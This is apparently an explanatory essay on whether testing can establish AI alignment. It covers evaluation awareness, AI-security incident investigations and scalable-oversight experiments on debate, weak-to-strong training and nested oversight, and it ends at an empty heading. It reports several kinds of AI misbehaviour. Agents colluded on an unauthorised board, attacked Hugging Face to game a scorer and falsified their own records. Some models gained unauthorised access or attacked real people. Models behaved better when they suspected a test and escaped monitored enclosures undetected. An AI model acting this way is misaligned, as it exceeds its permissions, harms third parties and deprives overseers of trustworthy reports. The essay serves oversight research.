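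The worst case is pessimistic, since people usually know something about a new situation before they enter it. If they had good grounds to think that the system would fail in no more than a tenth of the untested situations, the bound would be 0.2 percent. Those grounds would have to come from an understanding of why the system behaves as it does, or from a record of how earlier systems coped with new situations, because the 3,000 trials cannot provide them. Barak trusts such a record, but Harms thinks it is insufficient. For Yudkowsky and Soares, a small *s* could still be dangerous, because the one untested decision in a billion could be whether to take over.

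Developers may also misjudge how common an untested kind of situation is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Each happened during a cybersecurity test from the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the model to the internet.

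Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as these four, which makes the rate one in 120 million. An earlier search had covered only the roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed that Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test. It found three of the four cases, or one in 47,000. The fourth was in a batch of transcripts with internet access that the earlier search had missed. The second rate is more than 2,500 times the first, although both come from nearly the same incidents. Which one to use for a forecast depends on how often somebody will make a similar mistake, and people cannot work that out from the model's behaviour.

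### Systems that recognise a test

Tests can also mislead because a model may recognise that it is, or may be, being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it behaved well only when it thought it might be under test, the share *s* of real use that is of an untested kind would be 100 percent, and even a million clean trials would not show how it behaves in real use.

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars could detect a laboratory emissions test and make the engine run cleaner during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers from West Virginia University had exposed the difference by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model could learn to detect tests and behave differently during them without anyone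 intending it, because its training data includes a great deal about how people test language models.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, studies the problem as part of its work on whether models would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) covers four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. When AISI showed them records of ordinary coding tasks, they did little better than chance at telling its staff's real sessions from those its test software had produced. But two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, could tell the sabotage tests from real use when AISI asked them to. Apparently the scenarios gave the tests away, not the software. This is a problem for testers because a scenario that offers a model a good opportunity for sabotage is bound to look unusual.

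In later tests, UK AISI saw no spontaneous sabotage attempts by two stronger models, Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. It called this encouraging but cautioned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that the models behaved well because they knew they were being tested. These caveats correspond to the same two reasons for doubt, distribution shift and evaluation awareness.

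UK AISI returned to the subject in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

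The alarming figure of 96 percent does not show that the model can tell tests from real use. Every run was a test, and a model that asked itself the same question during all its real work would score just as high. The corresponding figure for real use is needed to judge whether the model can recognise tests, along with evidence of what it does differently as a result to judge whether that matters.

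There is some evidence that models act differently when they think they are being tested. Anthropic's investigators have tools that detect patterns in a model's internal activity, including thoughts it does not write down. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports their finding that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a substantive choice, in 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit. The figure for three earlier models was between 32 and 36 percent. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made. The complaint is fair, because readers need that comparison to know how much to discount a good result.

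*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) compared a newer and an older model on a task in which they could take a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the task opened with a line stating that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, took the shortcut in 7 percent of runs with the line and 34 percent without it. The older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, at 53 percent with the line and 57 percent without it. The experiment tested only one line in one task, and the author, who did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative. Still, a developer who had seen only the runs with the line would have thought the problem almost solved in Fable 5.2, when the model cheated nearly five times as often without it.

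Models also make the opposite mistake and take real situations for tests. During a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the evaluation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its belief that nothing was real therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and may sometimes have been closer to an excuse.

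Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This advice seems sound, because a model that can convince itself during a test that its victims are imaginary could do the same in real use. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test, however, is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

### What happened in July 2026

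The largest incident so far involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

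In early July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. The agents ran on several models, and each was supposed to work in isolation. But about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

Through an oversight, the test's designers had given many of the agents impossible tasks, and the agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring program worked, and only secondarily, if at all, to steal answers. They joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They believed the scorer would check how they had arrived at their answers, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put that check in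 place, and a much simpler form of cheating would have worked.

The developers had meant the agents to be isolated and the tasks to be solvable, but both plans had failed before any agent attacked anyone. A third problem may be harder to guard against, because tests on single agents reveal little about how a large group will behave. METR traces the main message board to one agent, and more than 50 others joined it within a few hours. If one agent in 10,000 would start such a board, a figure chosen purely for illustration, a trial with 300 agents would have a 97 percent chance of including none that would. A run with 30,000 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one, and the other agents would only have to join its board.

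Barak can point to the incident as the kind of failure he predicted. It was large and visible but fell far short of catastrophe, and outsiders were able to study it within weeks. Other details support his critics. Some agents risked their own scores in experiments to gather information for the group, and one named a successor to continue its work. These agents were pursuing the same goal at the same time, so their behavior is not evidence that a model would wait for a later generation to seize power. But it does make cooperation between AI systems seem less far-fetched than when Barak was writing in 2025.

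The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done. The investigators found small falsified passages in about 7 percent of the transcripts they checked for this. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. People can learn from a failure only if they can find out what happened, and falsified records make that harder.

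One of the investigators, writing separately in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), calls the incident "a major warning shot" and adds that it might be the last. These systems misbehaved openly, but there may be no further warnings if the next ones have the same inclinations and are better at not getting caught.

### Are today's models informative enough?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has compared studying early language models to trying to learn psychology from bacteria. Those models could barely stay on topic for a page, so nobody could have learned from them how a system behaves when it has plans and something to hide.

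Still, biologists have learned a great deal from bacteria. The biologist Jacques Monod, who helped work out how bacteria switch their genes on and off, liked to say that what is true of *E. coli* is true of the elephant. That is roughly right for how genes work, but not for grief, which bacteria don't have. How much a simple system can teach us depends on whether it has the feature we want to study.

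Today's models show many of the behaviours that matter, such as cheating on tests, misreporting what they have done and cooperating against instructions, so researchers can observe these behaviours and try out remedies. They can also study how behaviour changes with scale. A commenter under Barak's post describes a familiar pattern that occurs when developers train a model against an imperfect measure of quality. At first, both the measure and the real quality improve, but with enough further training the measure keeps rising while the quality falls. Someone who looked only at the early part would draw the wrong conclusion. Barak accepts that behaviour can get worse with scale, but expects developers who keep measuring to notice.

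Whether overseers will notice a model misbehaving depends on how well it can hide what it is doing, and models are getting better at hiding things. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One such property is that models need to write out their reasoning to do anything hard, so people can read it. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematical problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among tested models was problems that would take about 6 minutes.

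AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated enclosure while a monitoring program watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest enclosure, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it got out unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly every attempt that required the most complicated actions. This evidence suggests that models cannot yet hide every kind of action, but they may be a good deal closer to being able to than they were a year ago.

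Amodei's comparison is therefore somewhat weaker now, but this helps less than people might have hoped. Current models resemble the systems people worry about closely enough to be worth studying, but that resemblance also makes their test results harder to trust. Studying them also cannot provide an example of a system that could have taken over and chose not to.

### Carlsmith's plan for crossing the gap

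In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) separates the claim that superintelligent agents might have the option of permanently disempowering humanity from the claim that they might be motivated to take it. He asks listeners who doubt the first claim to consider the second on its own, since they would presumably be frightened if they turned out to be wrong about the first. He wants a system whose motives would lead it not to take the option, and he accepts that nobody can test this by giving it the option.

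In the essay on which he based the talk, Carlsmith calls a situation safe if the system has no real chance of getting away with a takeover, and dangerous if it has one. He proposes four steps:

1. Train the system to follow instructions in safe situations, and assess accurately whether it does.
2. Make sure that it isn't faking, that is, behaving well in order to mislead people about what it would do in a dangerous situation.
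3. Study how its behaviour carries over from familiar safe situations to unfamiliar ones, until there are good grounds to expect that it will also carry over to dangerous ones.
4. Give it instructions that rule out taking over.

In the third step, people would train a system in one kind of situation, predict how it will behave in another, and check. Each success is evidence for the method of prediction, and only indirectly for the particular system. Suppose researchers made one prediction about each of 300 new kinds of situation, and all 300 came true. By the 3/*n* rule, they could be 95 percent confident that at most 1 percent of new kinds would surprise them. If new kinds make up 1 percent of real use, those surprises would add at most about 0.01 percentage points to the failure rate, compared with a full point in the worst case. With 3,000 clean trials in familiar situations, the total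 would be at most about 0.11 percent instead of 1.1 percent.

This works only if the dangerous situation is representative of new situations in general. It might be for an honest system. Carlsmith hopes that a system which follows instructions in hundreds of unfamiliar settings, and isn't trying to manage how people see it, will also follow them when it has the power to take over. But for a system that is faking, this situation differs from all the others because it is the one the system has been waiting for, and the behavior that made the 300 predictions succeed would be part of the deception. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the second step.

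Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes test results harder to interpret. Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity for signs that it suspects a test, then suppress those signs and see whether its behaviour gets worse. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. A major advantage of this method is that researchers don't have to fool the model, but they must have found the right signs, and they can confirm that only on models whose deceptions they have uncovered by other means.

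Carlsmith's first step involves no danger, and people can repeat it as often as they like, but it is hard to "assess accurately" when a system writes something like a long proof or a plan for an economy. Even in safe conditions, if the assessor rewards work that only looks good, the system will learn that its work only has to look good.

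## How well do weaker judges supervise stronger systems in experiments?

If somebody knows the right answers to a task, researchers can measure how often an overseer mistakes work that only looks good for good work. They choose an overseer who is worse at the task than the AI system, give the overseer some kind of help in supervising it, and compare the results with an answer key that the overseer never sees. This is the closest anyone can come to rehearsing the supervision of a superintelligence. Methods meant to let overseers supervise systems that outperform them are called scalable oversight.

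### Amateurs supervising a better-informed model

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed an experiment she called sandwiching. It uses a model that does a task better than amateurs but worse than experts. The amateurs try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only mark the results at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without asking a doctor or opening a medical book. The model was trained on more medical research than any doctor has read, but also on discredited research and a lot of nonsense from social media. The amateurs are in roughly the position everyone would be in with a superintelligence, except that doctors catch their mistakes before any patient is harmed.

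In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified oversight experiment in which ten people answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that was often wrong. Five had exam questions on specialised subjects, and the other five had questions about a 5,000-word story they had only five minutes to read. People using the chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without it.

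That is a good result for such a simple method, but it rests on eight people, because Bowman and colleagues excluded one person in each group who had beaten the model without help. The chatbot's mistakes were also unintentional. The design needs experts who are better than the model, so it cannot be used for tasks where the model is better than everyone.

### Can a student outdo its teacher?

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the amateurs with a small language model. They trained a strong model on the weak model's answers, mistakes included, and the strong model ended up better than the weak one. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes how a GPT-4-level model, learning only from a GPT-2-level model, recovered a substantial part of the gap between them. Suppose the weak model is right 60 percent of the time, and the strong model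 would be right 80 percent of the time if trained on correct answers. If the strong model reaches 72 percent when trained on the weak model's answers, it has recovered 12 of the 20 points, or 60 percent of the gap.

A student can beat its teacher if the teacher's mistakes follow no pattern. If a teacher marks one sum in ten wrong at random, a student who already has some idea of arithmetic will still learn to add correctly. But if the teacher always forgets to carry the one, the student can learn that habit. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) proves something similar for a simple mathematical model of learning. If random scatter dominates the teacher's errors, a suitably designed student can always improve on the teacher, but if systematic bias dominates, improvement depends on further conditions. In the most favourable case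 that Oliveira and Paquette (2026) describe in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to a hundredth. In other cases the student gains less or nothing.

People judging a superintelligence would probably make many systematic mistakes, because a plausible but wrong argument tends to mislead most people in the same direction.

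The student also needs some knowledge of its own. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 154 versions of one language model and 317 of another, saved at successive points in their initial training on text, on a smaller model's judgements of which replies were more helpful or less harmful. The earliest versions did worse than their teacher. Later ones overtook it and then levelled off, which Yao and colleagues attribute to the teacher's errors. This suggests that the strong model mostly uses the labels to pick out an idea it already has. A superintelligence would surely have a good idea of what people mean by "harmless", which is a reason for hope. But it would also have a good idea of how people go wrong when they judge harm, and that idea would fit their labels, mistakes included, even better.

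In simulations by Yao and colleagues, a student that trained for too long fell back towards its teacher's level because it began to learn the teacher's mistakes as well. Researchers can see when to stop training by checking the student against an answer key, but overseers who lack one would have to guess.

One remedy is to train the strong model only on the weak model's most trustworthy answers. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a program that selects these answers by using the weak model's internal activity to predict which are correct. The program has to learn this from examples with known answers, which people might not have for the questions where they most need a superintelligence's help.

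A weak model that can tell when it is unsure may still not keep the strong model it trains from going wrong. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) looked for errors where the strong model was confident and the weak model was unsure, meaning that the strong model gave the better of two replies less than 25 percent confidence while the weak model gave it between 25 and 75 percent. Such cases made up between 0.2 and 16.2 percent of the strong model's errors in seven of eight settings, and 45.7 percent in the eighth. The strong model's confidence also varied most in that setting, so high variation might serve as a warning sign. Osooli and colleagues call these errors "deception", though the experiment does not show that the model meant to deceive anyone. They describe the evidence as exploratory because all the models came from one family, Llama.

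### Two experts arguing before a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally able AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a less able judge decides who is right. The judge only has to recognise a flaw once the other side has pointed it out, rather than find it alone. The proposal works if it is harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong and nobody argues back.

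Early experiments on debate had mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. Julian Michael and colleagues in 2023, and Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. But when Zachary Kenton and colleagues gave judges the same information as the debaters in 2024, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge to answer without a debate. Some of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from debaters supplying evidence rather than from judges reasoning better.

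Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test with human judges, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One pair concerned whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or focused on exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The 507 judges were members of the public, split across five versions of the experiment. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. Each judge chose a statement before reading and again afterward.

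Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. If debate had no effect, a change at least this large would be unlikely (*p* = .028). With a single adviser, the share did not really change (51.3 to 48.8 percent).

More than half of the improvement only brought the judges up to 50 percent, the score expected from guessing. That could happen if the debates made people doubt their false beliefs without showing them the truth. Judges with a single adviser already started at about 50 percent. The two groups finished about nine points apart, but with roughly a hundred people in each version, that difference could be due to chance.

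In another version, judges read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. They scored 58.4 percent, compared with 50.6 percent beforehand. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. But the score was not significantly better than guessing (*p* = 1.0, corrected for the number of tests). The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 49 to 67 percent, so the benefit may have carried over in full or not at all.

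Combining judges helped more. When Carro and colleagues pooled individual answers and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. A simple majority vote reached 62.5 percent. Letting people discuss the debate before their final choice added nothing. Judges who were at least 75 percent confident after a debate were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all judges. Confidence was a much poorer guide to accuracy in consultancy, where people became more confident but no more accurate.

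### Why AI judges are different

Weaker AI models benefited less reliably from the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48 percent. Most of the models started well ahead of the human judges, probably because their training data included the facts, so a debate could teach them little and could lower their accuracy.

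Carro and colleagues also assigned AI judges beliefs, half of them false, and let them discuss the debates in panels. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer about twice as often as a wrong one (16.5 against 8.6 percent). In panels of different models, they gave up wrong answers more often (27.8 against 11.1 percent). Copies of one model may not judge independently of each other. But the judges were told both to argue from their assigned belief and to change their minds if the debate gave them good reason, so some may just have been following one instruction more than the other.

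*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a clearer account of when an AI judge benefits from debate. A strong model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, another copy of the strong model, may agree or disagree with the solution, so neither copy has to defend a position it considers false. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

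The table shows the five pairs of models and the share of problems each model solves on its own. The gain is the change in a score that averages how well the judge recognises right solutions and how well it recognises wrong ones, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything.

| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the instructions |
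| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B, 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Claude Opus 4.5, 28.8% | 15.7 |

Where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. Approving a wrong solution does more harm in training than rejecting a correct one, because approval teaches the model to repeat the error. Replacing the critic with a second adviser did not match debate's results on the programming problems, so the benefit came from an independent check and not just from more computation.

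In the pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge mostly stopped checking for itself once there was a critic. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. In the other cases it mostly summarised what the two sides had said. This suggests testing beforehand whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge will verify what it is told. Elasky and colleagues treat this rule as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs.

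### Training a system to win over its judge

None of these debaters learned from the judge's verdicts. Debaters trained on those verdicts could learn what misleads the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker model. The weaker model could solve about two thirds of the problems itself and did not change during training. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure what was happening.

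Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers rose and then fell. The model had learned to persuade the judge instead of solving the problems. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent without a critic and at 74.7 percent with a critic that was rewarded for getting solutions rejected. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the 4.7-point gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak with a critic. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the small gain, since people who don't know the answers cannot tell when to stop training.

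Debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited how much the critic could write. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic too little room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training will by default produce models that exploit the judge. They could confirm that the limits worked because they knew which solutions were right.

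They also weakened the judge so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The critic then won with bluffs and invented quotations, but letting the proposer reply undid much of the damage. Elasky and colleagues had found that replies made no difference to the verdicts. The two results are compatible, because replies may help much more against a critic that has learned to bluff than against an honest one.

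### How realistic are the stand-ins?

In another test, Kenton and colleagues told the model to give wrong answers. Training soon made it ignore this instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. They call the test "relatively mild". An instruction in a prompt gives a model no reason to keep following it through training, whereas a model with aims of its own would have a reason to preserve them. Carlsmith's second step is meant to rule out that possibility.

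The debaters in Carro's experiment did argue for falsehoods, but only the ones the researchers assigned. A dishonest debater with assigned claims fools a judge who is right 65% of the time about a third of the time, but one that knew the judge's weaknesses and could pick its own claims could succeed every time. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that they measured average performance, not the worst case. Their debaters may also have been poor liars, because developers train these models to be truthful.

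The gap between judge and debater was also modest or fairly harmless in most of these experiments. Carro's human judges could follow every argument and lacked only facts that they could have looked up in a few minutes, whereas the worry about superintelligence is a gap in general intelligence. The puzzles that Gemini 3 Flash judged come closer to that, because it could solve only one in eight of them, but it could still check a proposed rule against the examples. Wider gaps are probably harder to handle, since Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2025 that oversight succeeds less often as the overseen system gets stronger. Judges may also differ from the systems they oversee in ways other than ability. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and debaters were similar models with similar training, and that people overseeing a superhuman system might fail in quite different ways.

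### Facts that the judge has not learned

The original case for debate assumes that the stronger system's advantage is that it can do more computation than the judge. Suppose two perfect chess players disagree about whether White can force checkmate within twenty moves from a given position. The judge could never work through all the possibilities, but can have the two play on from there, one as White and one as Black, and see whether checkmate comes within twenty moves. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that a judge of modest ability could in principle settle a large class of problems this way, including many it could never solve alone.

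In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026), Lechner, Pathak and colleagues doubt that this advantage is the one that matters. Computer scientists generally believe that no physical machine can quickly solve the hardest cases of such problems, however intelligent it is. When an AI system seems to do so, as AlphaFold does in predicting protein shapes, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. A superior system may therefore be ahead mainly because it has learned facts about the world that people have not.

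In a debate about chess, the judge knows the rules and can recognise checkmate. If a dispute instead depends on a pattern that one debater picked up from millions of measurements, the argument may never reach a point that the judge can confirm. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the share of mothers who died fell from over 10 percent to about 2 percent within months. Many doctors rejected his explanation because nobody had yet shown that germs cause disease, and he might well have lost a debate judged by them. The death figures were better evidence than any argument he could have made. People could likewise ask two AI debaters to name a measurement on which their predictions differ, then take that measurement, but this would not help with a decision whose effects take decades to appear.

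Lechner and colleagues also ask how debaters could learn the right answers. Debaters don't know beforehand how the judge will decide, and afterwards they are told only who won, not which answer was right. A few wrong verdicts can then cause many more mistakes. For any number *d* above 1, Lechner and colleagues construct a problem that debaters can learn after *d* mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge errs *k* times, the debaters' mistakes grow in proportion to *d* × *k*. For example, if *d* is 10 and the judge errs 20 times, they make on the order of 200 mistakes. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the share of mistakes can eventually fall to about the share of wrong labels, but in learning from debate it may never get that low.

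These are worst cases, and the model that Kenton and colleagues trained learned a good deal from a judge that was often wrong. But even the best panels of human judges in Carro's experiment were wrong in about a third of their verdicts, a very high error rate for a method this sensitive.

The theory also shows that, for some problems, debaters who cooperate learn the truth after a fixed number of mistakes, while debaters who oppose each other never learn it. Cooperation has some experimental support. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports a method in which two advisers work through their disagreement step by step and the judge checks the result. It beat debate by 6.3 percent on average with the weakest judges, but did about 3 percent worse with stronger ones. A weak judge may find it easier to check an agreement than to decide between opposing arguments.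 But two systems trying to mislead the judge would also agree with each other, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 cooperated without anyone asking them to. A judge can therefore rely on the advisers' agreement only with some independent reason to trust at least one of them.

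## Can trust be passed up a chain of ever stronger systems?

People might trust an AI adviser because a system they already trusted had checked it. Nested oversight is a plan to build trust this way in small steps. People first check a system slightly more able than themselves. Once they trust it, it helps them check a somewhat stronger one, which then helps with the next, until the chain reaches a superintelligence that nobody could have judged unaided.

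Developers take the idea seriously. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes bootstrapping, in which the previous generation of AI, already aligned, judges the new one. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* finds the same step in Anthropic's plan and in several by individual researchers. *Safety Cases* (2024) stresses that small steps also keep any system from facing an extreme distribution shift. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, hopes that people won't have to align a superintelligence themselves. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, he thinks it is "much easier" to build a model that matches people at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well.

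### Separate ratings for overseeing and evading

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how likely oversight is to succeed at every step of such a chain in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treat each check as a game between an overseer and a system trying to get past it. For each game, they rate every model separately on how well it oversees and how well it resists oversight. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, so an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in eleven.

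The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, which they measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected the ratings to be flat at first, because a player below some minimum ability cannot play at all, then to rise in a straight line, and finally to flatten again once the player is playing as well as the game allows.

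All three parts appeared when models wrote programs to play a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by landing on 1, 6, 11 and 16, and a model that has worked this out gains nothing from being smarter. If evading oversight had a similar ceiling, a superintelligence would be no better at it than a much weaker system that had reached the ceiling, and an overseer would only have to be good enough to beat a system at that level. Nobody knows whether real oversight has such a ceiling, and Engels and colleagues assume in their forecasts that it doesn't.

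### When more steps help

The chain works only if every step succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the steps' chances. Suppose the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to both ratings. In a one-step chain, the first overseer checks the final system directly. In a two-step chain, it checks a system 200 points above itself, which then checks the final system.

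If the overseer has no advantage, a single step succeeds 9.1 percent of the time. Two smaller steps succeed 24 percent of the time each, but the chance that both succeed is only 5.8 percent. If the task is easier for the overseer than for the evader, and this gives the overseer a head start worth 400 points, a single step becomes an even contest. With two steps, the overseer is effectively 200 points ahead each time, and the chain succeeds more often than not.

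| Number of steps | No advantage: each step | No advantage: whole chain | Head start: each step | Head start: whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 24.0% | 5.8% | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 31.7% | 3.2% | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 36.0% | 1.7% | 84.9% | 52.0% |

Even with a 400-point head start, adding a third step lowers the chance of success. The overseer still loses at least one game in eleven, however small the steps, so every extra step adds a risk that smaller gaps cannot remove. Ten steps would succeed only about 31 percent of the time. For a gap of 400 points, two steps succeed more often than one only if the head start is more than about 174 points. A chain is therefore worth building only if checking is a good deal easier than evading, and even then it should be short.

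These figures are for a chain in which every system tries to evade its overseer. If only one in ten did, each step of the two-step chain with a head start would go wrong 2.4 percent of the time, and the whole chain about 5 percent. Training systems that don't try to evade oversight could therefore matter far more than choosing the right number of steps. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* similarly says that bootstrapping works well while developers are preventing misalignment, but is less straightforward as a defence against a model that is already misaligned.

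### What the games suggest

Engels and colleagues measured the ratings in four games. In Mafia, villagers try to work out which player is secretly working against them. In debate, the overseer judges between two debaters. In the third game, the overseer inspects a computer program for a hidden flaw. The fourth is a war game in which the overseer tries to contain a fictional AI system while another model narrates and decides who won.

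*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* estimates that, with a gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, oversight would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent in code inspection and 9.4 percent in the war game. The debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The estimates fall as the overseen system gets stronger. The researchers' online summary, which has the same title, puts success close to zero once the gap reaches about 1,000 points, though guessing would keep a debate judge near 50 percent.

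The numbers come from models available in early 2025, playing simplified games. Those models covered a range of only 274 points, so even the estimates for a gap of 400 are extrapolations. The researchers instructed the models to evade oversight. They tested single steps and calculated the results for chains. For these reasons, 9.4 percent is not the chance of containing a real system.

How the ratings change with ability may be more informative. In Mafia, debate and the war game, overseers gained more from general ability than evaders did. In code inspection, evaders gained more, but mainly because stronger models more often produced a working program, and their hidden flaws were no harder to spot. General progress in AI therefore doesn't automatically favour either side, and developers have some freedom to choose forms of oversight that favour the overseer.

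Other dangerous technologies have to meet much stricter standards. Engels and colleagues cite the American requirement that a nuclear reactor's risk of core damage stay below one in 10,000 a year. They also point out that the risk recurs if developers need a new chain for each new generation of AI. If each chain had a 1 percent chance of ending in a permanent loss of control, people would have an even chance of still being in control after 69 generations. If the risk were 10 percent, their chance of still being in control would fall below half by the seventh generation.

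### Overseers with the same blind spots

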